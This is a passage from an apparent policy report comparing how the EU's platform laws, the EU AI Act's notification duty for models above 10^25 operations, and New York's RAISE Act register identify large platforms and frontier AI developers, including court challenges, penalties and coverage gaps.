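The DSA uses a simpler test. A platform or search engine qualifies for designation if at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it in an average month. A designated service must assess the risks it poses to society, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and pay an annual fee for its own supervision (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

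Since February 2023 online platforms, except those of small firms, have had to publish their average monthly EU users every six months. A platform only has to count its users, and the Commission decides whether it belongs on the list. The rule also covers platforms well below the threshold, so officials can see which ones are approaching it. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023. The total was 28 after it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

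A platform can't avoid designation by publishing a low audience figure or none at all, because the Commission may use other information. In December 2023 the Commission designated Pornhub, which had reported an audience of about 33 million, after an investigation found more than 45 million. Pornhub's legal challenge was still pending in October 2026, according to Peers.

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed which users should be counted. About 83 million people used its site each month, but Zalando sells its own stock there alongside goods from other sellers, and only the other sellers' part makes it a platform. Zalando estimated that part's audience at about 31 million, based on the other sellers' share of sales. The General Court rejected this argument in September 2025, ruling that the Commission was entitled to count all the users because Zalando couldn't tell which of them had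 seen only its own goods.

The same rule would be useful for training runs. A developer uses its chips for several purposes and could try to argue that much of that use should not count, as Ecuador's firms did with their revenue. An AI authority could count all of a developer's chip use towards the threshold except what the developer's records show was for something other than training. This would give the developer a reason to keep good records.

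ChatGPT's case was slow for a different reason. In October 2025 its owner, OpenAI, reported that 120.4 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature, nearly three times the threshold. The number was not in dispute, but the law covers platforms and search engines, and a chatbot that writes its own answers is not obviously either. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that ChatGPT should count as a search engine. The Commission hoped to decide by the end of March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026), but took until the end of August. By then the declared audience was 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). ChatGPT has until the end of December to comply, about 14 months after OpenAI published the first figure.

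A compute threshold could cause similar delays if the law is unclear about what it applies to. For example, if one company does a lot of further training on another company's model, officials must decide whether that is a new training run before they can compare the total compute with the threshold.

### Fighting a listing in court

Several firms have sued to get off one of the lists, mostly without success.

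| Firm | Law | Main point in dispute | Result in the General Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | DMA | Whether TikTok's position was entrenched | Lost, July 2024; appealed |
| Zalando | DSA | How to count users | Lost, September 2025; appealed |
| Amazon | DSA | Whether large online shops pose systemic risks | Lost, November 2025; appealed |
| Meta | DMA | Whether Messenger and Marketplace were important gateways | Lost on Messenger, won on Marketplace, June 2026 |
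| Apple | DMA | Whether its app stores were one service or five | Lost, July 2026 |
| Technius (Stripchat) | DSA | Legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard | Lost, October 2026 |

Peers reports that the appeals by Zalando and Amazon were still pending in mid-October 2026. The Commission has filed a cross-appeal in Amazon's case.

ByteDance's case has gone furthest. The company sued on 16 November 2023 and asked the court to suspend the designation in the meantime. The court refused on 9 February 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *EU General Court ruling rejecting Bytedance (TikTok) application for an interim order*), a month before the gatekeeper duties began. ByteDance then argued that TikTok was a challenger to bigger platforms and had no entrenched position. The judges agreed that this was true in 2018, but TikTok had since strengthened its position even though Meta and Alphabet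 had launched competing services (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Bytedance’s action dismissed by the CJEU*).

ByteDance appealed to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which heard the case in May 2026. On 15 October Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. The opinion covers only some of ByteDance's arguments, and the judges don't have to follow it. When the opinion came out, TikTok had been subject to the gatekeeper duties for about 31 months.

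The appeal is partly about how strong a rebuttal must be. ByteDance wanted the Commission to open an investigation whenever a firm raised doubts about the presumption. Biondi would require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", according to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. If a firm made such arguments, the Commission would have to investigate. Schrepel points out that in EU competition law, the authority must normally prove its case, and a company can bring new evidence to court. On Biondi's reading of the DMA, by contrast, the company must send all its evidence with its notification.

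A strict standard improves coverage because fewer firms can argue their way off the list, but it also leaves more firms on the list by mistake. How strict the standard should be depends on the burden that listing places on a firm. If an AI register required only a name, a contact address and a compute total, a wrongful entry would do little harm and a strict standard would be easy to defend. It would be harder to defend if registration led to audits or limits on what a developer could release.

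Meta's partial win shows how such a mistake can happen. On 31 July 2023, after firms had notified the Commission but before it made its decision, Meta limited how many items each user could list on Facebook's buying and selling service, Marketplace. The change removed the criterion the Commission had been using to identify business users, but the Commission relied on data from the three previous years. The General Court ruled that the Commission should have considered the change and had not properly explained its decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026).

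The court's annulment of Marketplace's designation changed little in practice. The Commission had already removed Marketplace from the list in April 2025 because it no longer had enough business users, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation* (2026). But by then Marketplace had been subject to the gatekeeper duties for about 13 months.

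Apple argued that it ran five app stores, one for each kind of device, and that only the iPhone's met the thresholds. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) reports that the court treated them as one service because all five exist to connect app developers with users. AI developers could similarly dispute with an authority whether related computations are one training run or several. The ruling suggests that a definition of a training run based on the purpose of the work would be harder to get round than one based on how the developer organises it.

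Apple also challenged the Commission's decision to classify iMessage as a kind of service that the DMA covers. The judges wouldn't consider this challenge, because the Commission hadn't designated iMessage and so the classification put no duties on Apple. Similarly, if the authority running a register first recorded that a developer had passed the threshold, and imposed duties only by a later decision, the developer might struggle to challenge the first entry in an EU court. A developer that won its rebuttal could also stay on the register without any duties, so that officials would still know whom to contact.

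None of these lawsuits automatically suspended the duties. As Wilson Sonsini noted in 2023, the compliance deadline keeps running while a firm appeals. Amazon persuaded a judge to let it delay publishing information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned that order about six months later. Pornhub and another pornography site, XVideos, asked for similar relief and didn't get it. In the United States, by contrast, lawsuits suspended the company-ownership register. Because an EU platform that sues must usually comply while it waits, it has less reason to bring a weak case.

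### Applying the method to training runs

The Commission can designate a platform that doesn't report its size because it can get the information elsewhere. Company accounts show turnover, stock markets give the value of listed firms, and market researchers can estimate audiences from surveys and web traffic. These estimates needn't be very accurate when a service is far above the threshold. An outside estimate of about 55 million users for ChatGPT would have been less than half the actual 120.4 million, but still above the 45 million threshold.

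Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from test scores were off by that same factor on average. That would be accurate enough to identify a run ten times above the threshold but not one just above it. An authority with only public information could therefore designate the developers of the very largest models but would have to ask the rest for information.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. A platform usually takes years to reach 45 million users, and the DMA's presumption requires three years above the threshold. A training run may be over in a few months, before anyone outside the company has heard of it. The DMA's procedure can also take about 15 months: two to notify, about two for the Commission to decide, five for an investigation and six to comply. By then the developer may well have replaced the model.

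Listing developers instead of models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, would reduce this problem. Similarly, once a firm is a gatekeeper under the DMA, it must notify the Commission within two months whenever another of its services passes the user thresholds. An AI authority could designate a developer once, after its first large model, and then require notice of each new run before it began, so the slow procedure would delay only the first entry.

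One advantage of a compute threshold over an audience threshold is that the number of operations in a finished training run never changes, so an authority only has to establish it once. The Commission, by contrast, has had to delist Marketplace and Stripchat, and will have to keep checking services whose audiences rise and fall around 45 million.

The leading AI developers are about as few and as well known as the gatekeepers, and an authority could probably designate them just as easily. The comparison is weaker for newcomers, because a developer can pass a compute threshold before it has any users, and may never have any if it keeps its model for its own use. A platform needs tens of millions of European users to qualify under either law, so Europeans will have heard of it by then, wherever it is based.

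Whether developers would have to comply while they sued depends more on the legal system than on what the register covers. Under an EU register they probably would, as platforms do under the platform laws, and the EU AI Act already follows those laws in combining a threshold, a duty to notify and a power to designate. Courts would be more likely to suspend an American register, as they did the company-ownership rules. In either place, a power to designate developers that fail to notify would be of little use against one the authority did not know about, unless it had records from someone else, such as the companies that rent out chips.

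## The EU AI Act's notification duty for large models

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. As under the platform laws, the Commission can designate a model whose developer hasn't notified it. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission must publish a list of the models, but neither a list nor a count of notifications appears to be public, so outsiders can't work out what share of these models the Commission knows about.

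### When a developer must notify

Articles 51 and 52 cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Stricter rules apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities would be hard to prove case by case, so under Article 51 a model is presumed to have them once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Commission must change this threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, according to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

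Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but the European Commission's current *Article 52* keeps the original wording.

Because training runs may last only a few months, the words "becomes known" make a large difference to when a developer must notify the Commission. Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations at a steady pace over 90 days. The run passes the threshold on day 30. A deadline counted from that date would fall on day 44, nearly halfway through. But the developer knows the planned total before the run starts, so the two weeks begin then. The European Commission's FAQ says it expects developers to estimate their compute before a large pre-training run begins. The Commission could therefore learn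 of a model months before release, much sooner than the platform laws' procedure would allow.

Developers may choose how to count training compute. The Commission suggests one method based on the model's architecture and another based on the hardware. Compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the total unless the data is public, but compute used to train the model that generated the data does not count. Officials could check the total only against records from the developer or whoever supplied the chips.

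For now, the Commission treats everything a developer does after one large pre-training run as part of the same model, even if the developer sells the results under several names. If pre-training takes 8 × 10^24 operations and later training adds 3 × 10^24, the model passes the threshold during the later stage and the developer must notify then. If a different company does the later training, that company becomes responsible for the modified model once it uses more than about a third of the original compute. If it can't estimate the original figure and the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25. The Commission calls this test indicative and may change it.

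### Rebuttal and designation

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, for example by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. Safety measures generally don't count, because a model that needs them still presents a risk. Until the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

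About a quarter of the services that met the Digital Markets Act's thresholds in the first round avoided designation in this way. AI developers might succeed as often, because a model trained with just over 10^25 floating-point operations can be far less capable than the leading models. The Commission may consider evidence that a developer sends after its notification, so the procedure is less strict than the one Advocate General Biondi described for gatekeepers.

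If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified, it may itself designate the model. It may also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The scheme therefore requires developers to apply, with designation by the Commission as a fallback. A model acquires its legal status automatically, and the extra duties apply as soon as it passes the threshold, whether or not the Commission knows about it. But its entry on the list depends on the developer coming forward or the Commission finding out some other way, and even then the Act permits designation without requiring it.

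### The first year and the August 2026 requests

From August 2025 to August 2026, developers had to comply but the Commission couldn't fine them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its AI Office, which supervises these models, received information from developers and talked with them about compliance. Most of the relevant developers signed a code of practice on how to meet their duties.

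Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, require safety measures and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A company can also be fined for giving a false or incomplete answer to a request for information.

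The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

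It isn't clear whether the best-known laboratories received requests. Mondaq (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had, but Cornelißen wrote that the Commission hadn't said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one, and that most requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. A focus on less familiar companies would fit the Commission's guidelines. Companies that haven't signed the code can expect more requests and will have to give more detail, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

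If Cornelißen's account is right, the AI Office was doing something like what the Pensions Regulator does when it writes to employers it can name. The requests are known to have covered safety, security, copyright and transparency, but it isn't clear that officials were looking for missing notifications. The figure of "more than 30" also isn't a count of developers with models above 10^25 operations, because some of the Act's duties cover much smaller general-purpose models, typically from about 10^23 operations.

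The AI Office also opened three reporting channels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). One is for complaints about AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than the models behind them. Another is for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies can report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), so they cannot use the channel to report a missing notification under Article 52. They must also identify themselves, which may deter a company that depends on the developer it is reporting.

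That leaves the whistleblower tool, which people who work with a developer can use anonymously. To report a missing notification, an employee would have to know roughly how much compute the model's training used and that the company hadn't notified the Commission, and few people in a large laboratory may know both.

### No public list and no public count

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It gives no date for the first list. Neither a list nor the number of notifications appears in the Commission's announcement that enforcement had begun, its explanation of the new powers, or its main page about the law, *AI Act*. Some unofficial websites claim to have a list, but they are unreliable because the Commission hasn't published one to copy.

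Trade secrets might justify withholding a compute total or the name of an unreleased model, but not the name of a model that its developer advertises. The Commission may still be considering rebuttals, or it may have received few notifications. In its answers to frequently asked questions, it tells developers to notify "without any further delay", which suggests some were late, though this may only be a general reminder.

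A public list would help the Commission find models it hasn't been notified about. Rivals and journalists could compare the list with the models on sale and report any that were missing. Without a public list, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has failed to notify the Commission or has done so in confidence.

### Outside counts of models above 10^25

Epoch AI's list is the best available substitute for an official count. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above the threshold. It rated its confidence in each estimate, and fewer than a third received the highest rating.

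| Epoch AI's rating | Models | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | Model size and amount of data, or details of the hardware and training time |
| Low precision | 14 | Test scores, training costs or partial technical details |
| Speculative | 10 | The model's performance and the developer's computing resources |
| Probably below 10^25, but possibly above | 22 | Too little information, or a range that includes the threshold |

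Eight of the 14 low-precision estimates are no higher than 2.2 × 10^25, so those models would fall below the threshold if their estimates were too high by a little more than a factor of two. Estimates may tend to be too high, at least for Anthropic's models. In the company's December 2026 disclosures, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the computing resources needed to train Claude, IT之家 reported.

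Epoch AI and the Commission also count models slightly differently. Both treat versions that share a pre-training run as one model, but outsiders often can't tell which versions share one. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, though it thinks they were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the Commission would count all three as one.

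Epoch AI's list would be a poor measure of compliance today even if it were perfect. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027, which exempts most of the 33 for now. The exemption can also cover a product released in 2026 under a new name if it comes from an older pre-training run. The European Commission acknowledges that determining whether a product qualifies may require technical details that aren't public.

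Coverage today depends on the number of newer models above 10^25, and there is only a forecast to go on. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. The EU's total should be larger, because it also includes models between 10^25 and 10^26. But the forecast assumed that training runs would keep growing quickly, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26. The number of models that should be on the EU's list could plausibly be anywhere from a couple of dozen to well over a hundred.

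Compliance with a related duty is easier to see. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Irish research group AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that, a few days after enforcement began, it had found 39 summaries and thought 20 models still lacked one. Coverage was therefore about two-thirds, well above the 35 percent for European data centres in their first round. The figure is rough because some summaries cover several models and AIAL found many of the summaries only after a long search.

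Many of the summaries had appeared recently, which suggests that approaching enforcement helped prompt them. Compliance with the notification duty may have been higher, because notifying takes less work and the developer tells only the Commission. But outsiders can see when a summary is missing, so developers may feel more pressure to publish one than to send a confidential notice.

### Models that stay inside a company

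Laboratories often use models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Anthropic's charts from December 2026 include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored clearly higher than Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

It is disputed whether a developer must notify the Commission of a model before releasing it. The case against rests on the Act's definitions, which appear alongside the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The duty to notify falls on the provider, defined as someone who puts a model on the market or into service. On this reading, nobody has a duty to notify until release.

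The argument for a duty before release rests on the wording of the deadline. Developers usually finish training before they release a model, so if the duty began at release, the words "becomes known that it will be met" would serve almost no purpose. The Commission also holds that developers must notify when they know they are "developing one of the most advanced models". This reading is the more convincing one for a model that the developer intends to sell in the EU. Because the Commission treats all versions from one pre-training run as the same model, a plan to release any of them should be enough to trigger the duty.

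The argument is less convincing for a model that the developer means to keep for internal use. The European Commission says that internal use counts as putting a model on the market "at least" where the company couldn't offer a product or service to others in the EU without it, or where the use affects the rights of people there. A hidden model that checks every customer's request to a chatbot would probably qualify. A model that helps engineers design the next model might not, since the company could argue that its products would work without it. The words "at least" leave room for a wider interpretation, but the EU's courts would make the final decision.

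The practical gap may therefore be small for models headed for release and large for models a company uses only for its own research. Some companies may also start training a model before deciding whether to release it. A register intended to give early warning would need to cover these models explicitly, for instance by tying the duty to the training run instead of the model's placement on the market.

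### Developers without an EU presence

The Act applies to a developer anywhere in the world if it supplies its model in the EU, even free of charge. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before supplying its model. Developers of smaller open-source models may be exempt from this requirement, but developers of models with systemic risk are not.

The rule affects nearly all the major developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 companies, and only Mistral is European. Most of the American companies have offices and paying customers in the EU, so they have something to lose if the Commission fines them or restricts a model. A company that posts a model online for anyone to download may have no offices or paying customers there. The Commission could still designate the model, but it might struggle to collect a fine, and a recall wouldn't remove copies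 already downloaded.

AIAL's search suggests that a developer's distance from the EU affects compliance. It found a training-data summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and several others had recently released models. Some of those companies may not legally count as having supplied a model in the EU, or may have relied on the exemption for older models. But Epoch AI's list includes models from three Chinese companies (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI), so officials can't assume that Chinese models are too small for the register.

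A foreign developer that keeps its model out of the EU altogether has no duty to notify. Its absence would not count as a gap in the register's coverage, though officials worried about the model's effects might still want to know about it.

### Does a regulator that knows the names need a default?

Automatic inclusion would probably add few or none of the best-known developers. Epoch AI's list has only a dozen companies, and the Commission already talks to the leading developers and has written to more than 30 companies. An official who hasn't heard from one of them can ask, and the company risks a fine if it gives a false answer. One could argue that the Commission therefore needs no automatic entry at all, and for the best-known developers this argument is strong.

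It is weaker for newcomers. Epoch AI's list includes a model from Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which few people would have named as a frontier developer. Epoch AI has also estimated that the leading laboratories, including those within Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest presumably runs finished models or does other work, but some of its owners could afford a training run of 10^25 operations.

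Officials also can't tell from a company's name what it has trained. The EU's list covers models, and one developer may start several large runs in a year, so the AI Office would have to keep asking developers about new ones. Christoph describes the office's staff as small for the job, and cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

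Automatic inclusion wouldn't solve either problem by itself, because the Commission can't register a training run it doesn't know about. It might help more if the AI Office, using its power to request information, regularly asked every company with enough chips whether it had passed 10^25 operations or planned to. Every company would have to answer, just as the Pensions Regulator requires a declaration even from employers with nobody to enrol. Officials would first need to know which companies have the chips.

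## New York's registration portal for frontier AI developers

New York law will soon require a public list connected to frontier AI, which the EU has yet to produce. The list will name companies, not models, and a company gets onto it only by filing a form. The state opened its online portal on 10 November 2026 and gave large developers until 1 January 2027 to register, so no coverage figure exists yet. For now, the best evidence is the wording of the law, which determines who has to file and what a company risks if it doesn't.

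### Who has to file

The duty is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the original text before it took effect.

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) bars a "large frontier developer" from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs.

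The amending bill, also published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later training. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained such a model or started to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

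A company that makes small changes to someone else's model probably doesn't have to file, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute the company itself has used or intends to use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) similarly interprets the law as excluding companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them.

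The law is less clear about when a first-time developer must file. The definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun training, which suggests the filing is due before the run starts. But the ban applies to frontier models, and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that it has no such model until the run passes that total. The first reading fits better with the law's reference to companies that intend to use that much compute.

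The revenue test leaves out some developers that a register of training runs would include. An earlier version of the law defined large developers by compute, but the amendments replaced this with revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion but sold almost nothing could train a model with 10^27 operations and have no duty to file. It would still have to publish a short report on the model at release and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 has no duty to file until 2028.

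Revenue counts across companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology group would meet the revenue test, while one in which the group held only a minority stake might not. The law exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium.

Officials usually know of a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but they are less likely to know that it has trained a large model. Such a company need not be in the AI business, as Aramco's appearance on Epoch AI's list shows. However, a bank that used 10^26 operations to train a model only to predict share prices would not have to file, because the law covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

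### Developers instead of training runs

A disclosure statement must list the developer's names, the addresses of its headquarters and each New York office, certain owners, and three people officials can contact. Section 1428 doesn't require any information about the developer's models, such as how many it has trained or how much compute they took.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model gets a new owner. Suppose a company files in January 2027 and then trains four models above 10^26 operations before the end of 2028. If its owners, addresses and contacts stay the same, it has nothing new to file. The register would be a complete list of companies, but officials could not tell from it that the four runs had taken place.

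New York's register lists developers, the approach Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, so officials have to find each developer only once, and the list probably needs no more than a dozen or two entries. But the entries contain much less information than those McKernon and colleagues proposed, which would describe each model.

Other parts of the Act provide some of the missing information. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a frontier model, with details such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their frontier models internally. These quarterly summaries give New York some information about unreleased models, which the EU's notification duty may miss. None of these documents has to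 include a compute total.

The state could ask for more information without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office that receives it may make rules about additional reporting. A rule requiring developers to list their large training runs would probably be lawful, and would bring the list of companies closer to a register of runs.

The ownership details may be more sensitive than the rest of the form. A privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent, including anyone who held one in the past five years. A publicly traded company needs to name only those who own at least half of it, and most such companies have no owner of that size. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The law is unclear on whether that list will include the owners.

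### Models below 10^26 operations

According to Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure, most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. A register of training runs above that threshold would omit them even if Anthropic complied fully, so it matters whether a register lists developers or runs.

A register of developers avoids part of this problem because a developer must file if even one of its models is above the threshold. If a company releases six models in a year, five trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each and one with 2 × 10^26, a register of runs would include only the largest model, while New York's would include the company. Officials would then know whom to call with a question about any of the six.

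They might not have a right to an answer, though. The Act's main duties apply only to frontier models, so the company wouldn't have to publish a report on the other five, which fall below the threshold, or tell the state about a serious incident involving one of them.

A company that has never used more than 10^26 operations to train a model stays off the register, however capable its models are. The version of the law signed in December 2025 would also have covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, if the training cost more than $5 million, according to Cozen O'Connor's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The final text omits this provision.

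Established developers could also drop off the register as algorithms improve. The ban applies only to companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, so a leading laboratory that retired its last model above 10^26 operations and trained all its new ones with less could let its filing lapse. The office can recommend changes in annual reports starting in 2028, but the legislature would have to change the threshold because it is in the statute. A lower threshold, such as the 10^25 operations that Anthropic recommends, would make established developers less likely to drop off.

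### The price of not filing

A company that operates a frontier model in New York without a current filing can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, or 0.073 percent of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the duty applies. The penalty is the same for larger companies. British employers with at least 500 staff face a daily fine of £10,000 for ignoring their pension duties, which is more than ten times as much. Many of these employers are far smaller than a frontier AI developer.

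The state can impose the penalty only after giving notice and holding a hearing, so a company that overlooked the duty should get a warning before it has to pay. The law doesn't specify whether the days before the notice count toward the penalty.

Under the Act, the attorney general can also seek larger fines in court, of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) presents these as the fines for failing to register, but the Act's text leaves this open. They apply when a large developer "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires, and to certain false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own safety framework.

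The state could reasonably argue that a disclosure statement is a document the developer must transmit to it. Section 1428 also makes the daily penalty an addition to "any other penalty or liability" under the Act, so the smaller fine doesn't rule out the larger one. A company could contest this, because section 1428 consistently refers to filing a statement, while the Act uses "transmit" for the quarterly risk summaries. Courts also often prefer a specific penalty to a general one.

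EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general sues over failures such as missing reports, while the regulator penalises certain disclosure and payment violations. Chip Dispatch describes a different division of enforcement duties, and reports that a spokesperson declined to give specifics about what the state would do to companies that don't register.

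Even the larger fines are small for the companies concerned:

| Penalty | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a day for a year | 0.073% | 0.00073% |
| $1 million for a first violation | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| $3 million for a later violation | 0.6% | 0.006% |

The version the legislature passed in 2025, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), set the maximum fines ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The EU's maximum fines rise with turnover, but the fines in either New York version would not cost a very large company a noticeable part of its revenue.

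Large developers must also pay the cost of administering the Act, which the state divides among them in "pro rata shares", though the law doesn't define how to calculate these. If the cost were $10 million a year and ten developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million, far more than a year of daily penalties. A company could therefore save more by avoiding its share than it would lose in daily penalties, but only if the state never found it. Otherwise, it would owe both the unpaid share and the penalty.

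Sharing the cost also gives registered developers a reason to report a rival that hasn't registered. In the same example, if one of the ten didn't register, the other nine would each pay about $1.11 million. The extra $110,000 is trivial for such companies, so it would probably matter less than the competitive motive behind Opera's lawsuit over Microsoft's Edge browser.

### Why a developer might register anyway

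With penalties this low, a developer that considered only the fines might not file. The best-known developers will probably register anyway, because they are too prominent to escape notice and the little information they must provide, such as offices and contacts, reveals no secrets about their models.

The Act's other duties apply whether or not a developer files. A large developer must publish a framework on its website explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and anyone can check whether it has. A company that publishes the framework but refuses to file has shown that it considers itself covered, so it gains almost nothing by staying off the list. A company that neither publishes nor files breaks several rules, and the larger fines clearly apply to the missing framework.

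Even a small chance that the ban will cut off a company's access to New York's customers could matter more to it than $365,000 in fines. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows the attorney general to ask a court to stop a business's repeated or persistent illegal acts, and the RAISE Act leaves remedies under other laws in place. A court might hesitate, though, to shut off a popular chatbot over a missing form.

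Customers may also care whether a developer is registered. The register belongs to the New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The Act doesn't include the ban that Hadfield and colleagues proposed on buying services from unregistered developers, but compliance staff at banks and insurers might be reluctant to use such developers once they can check an official list.

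The large developers also support the law, at least in public. 張 (2026) reports in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against it for a year, then came out in favour about a month after Hochul signed it. 張 also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed having similar laws in two large states. Their support came after the amendments had been agreed in outline, and a company may accept a duty once it is easy to meet and applies to its rivals. This support is reasonable evidence that these four will file, but it is no evidence about companies that took no part in the debate.

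The legislature found that when disclosure was voluntary, the major developers had begun to publish safety frameworks, but not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. Because the registration duty mainly adds a short form to what the leading companies already do, most of them will probably register. That would achieve good coverage, but it would not greatly change what the state knows about them.

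### Who will look for missing developers

A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), operates the register. It got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, only in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Gilman previously ran compliance at an AI security company.

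On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, to lead enforcement of the Act. The unit will also handle other state laws on chatbots and intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Its head is Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. EconoTimes reported that the unit was still hiring.

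Even a small staff can check on well-known companies, but it will be harder to discover that an unfamiliar one has passed 10^26 operations, because the Act doesn't require compute providers or anyone else to report the run. The attorney general has a whistleblower portal for technology workers, which the attorney general's office publicised in September, according to Spangler. An employee could easily check whether their company had filed, because New York's list will be public. This isn't yet possible in the EU.

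New York also lacks the European Commission's power to designate. Developers must apply, and the public list includes only those "who have filed disclosure statements". If officials are sure that a company belongs on the list, they can fine or sue it but can't add its name themselves. Letting the office list a company provisionally, with a right of rebuttal, would close that gap for developers it already knows about.

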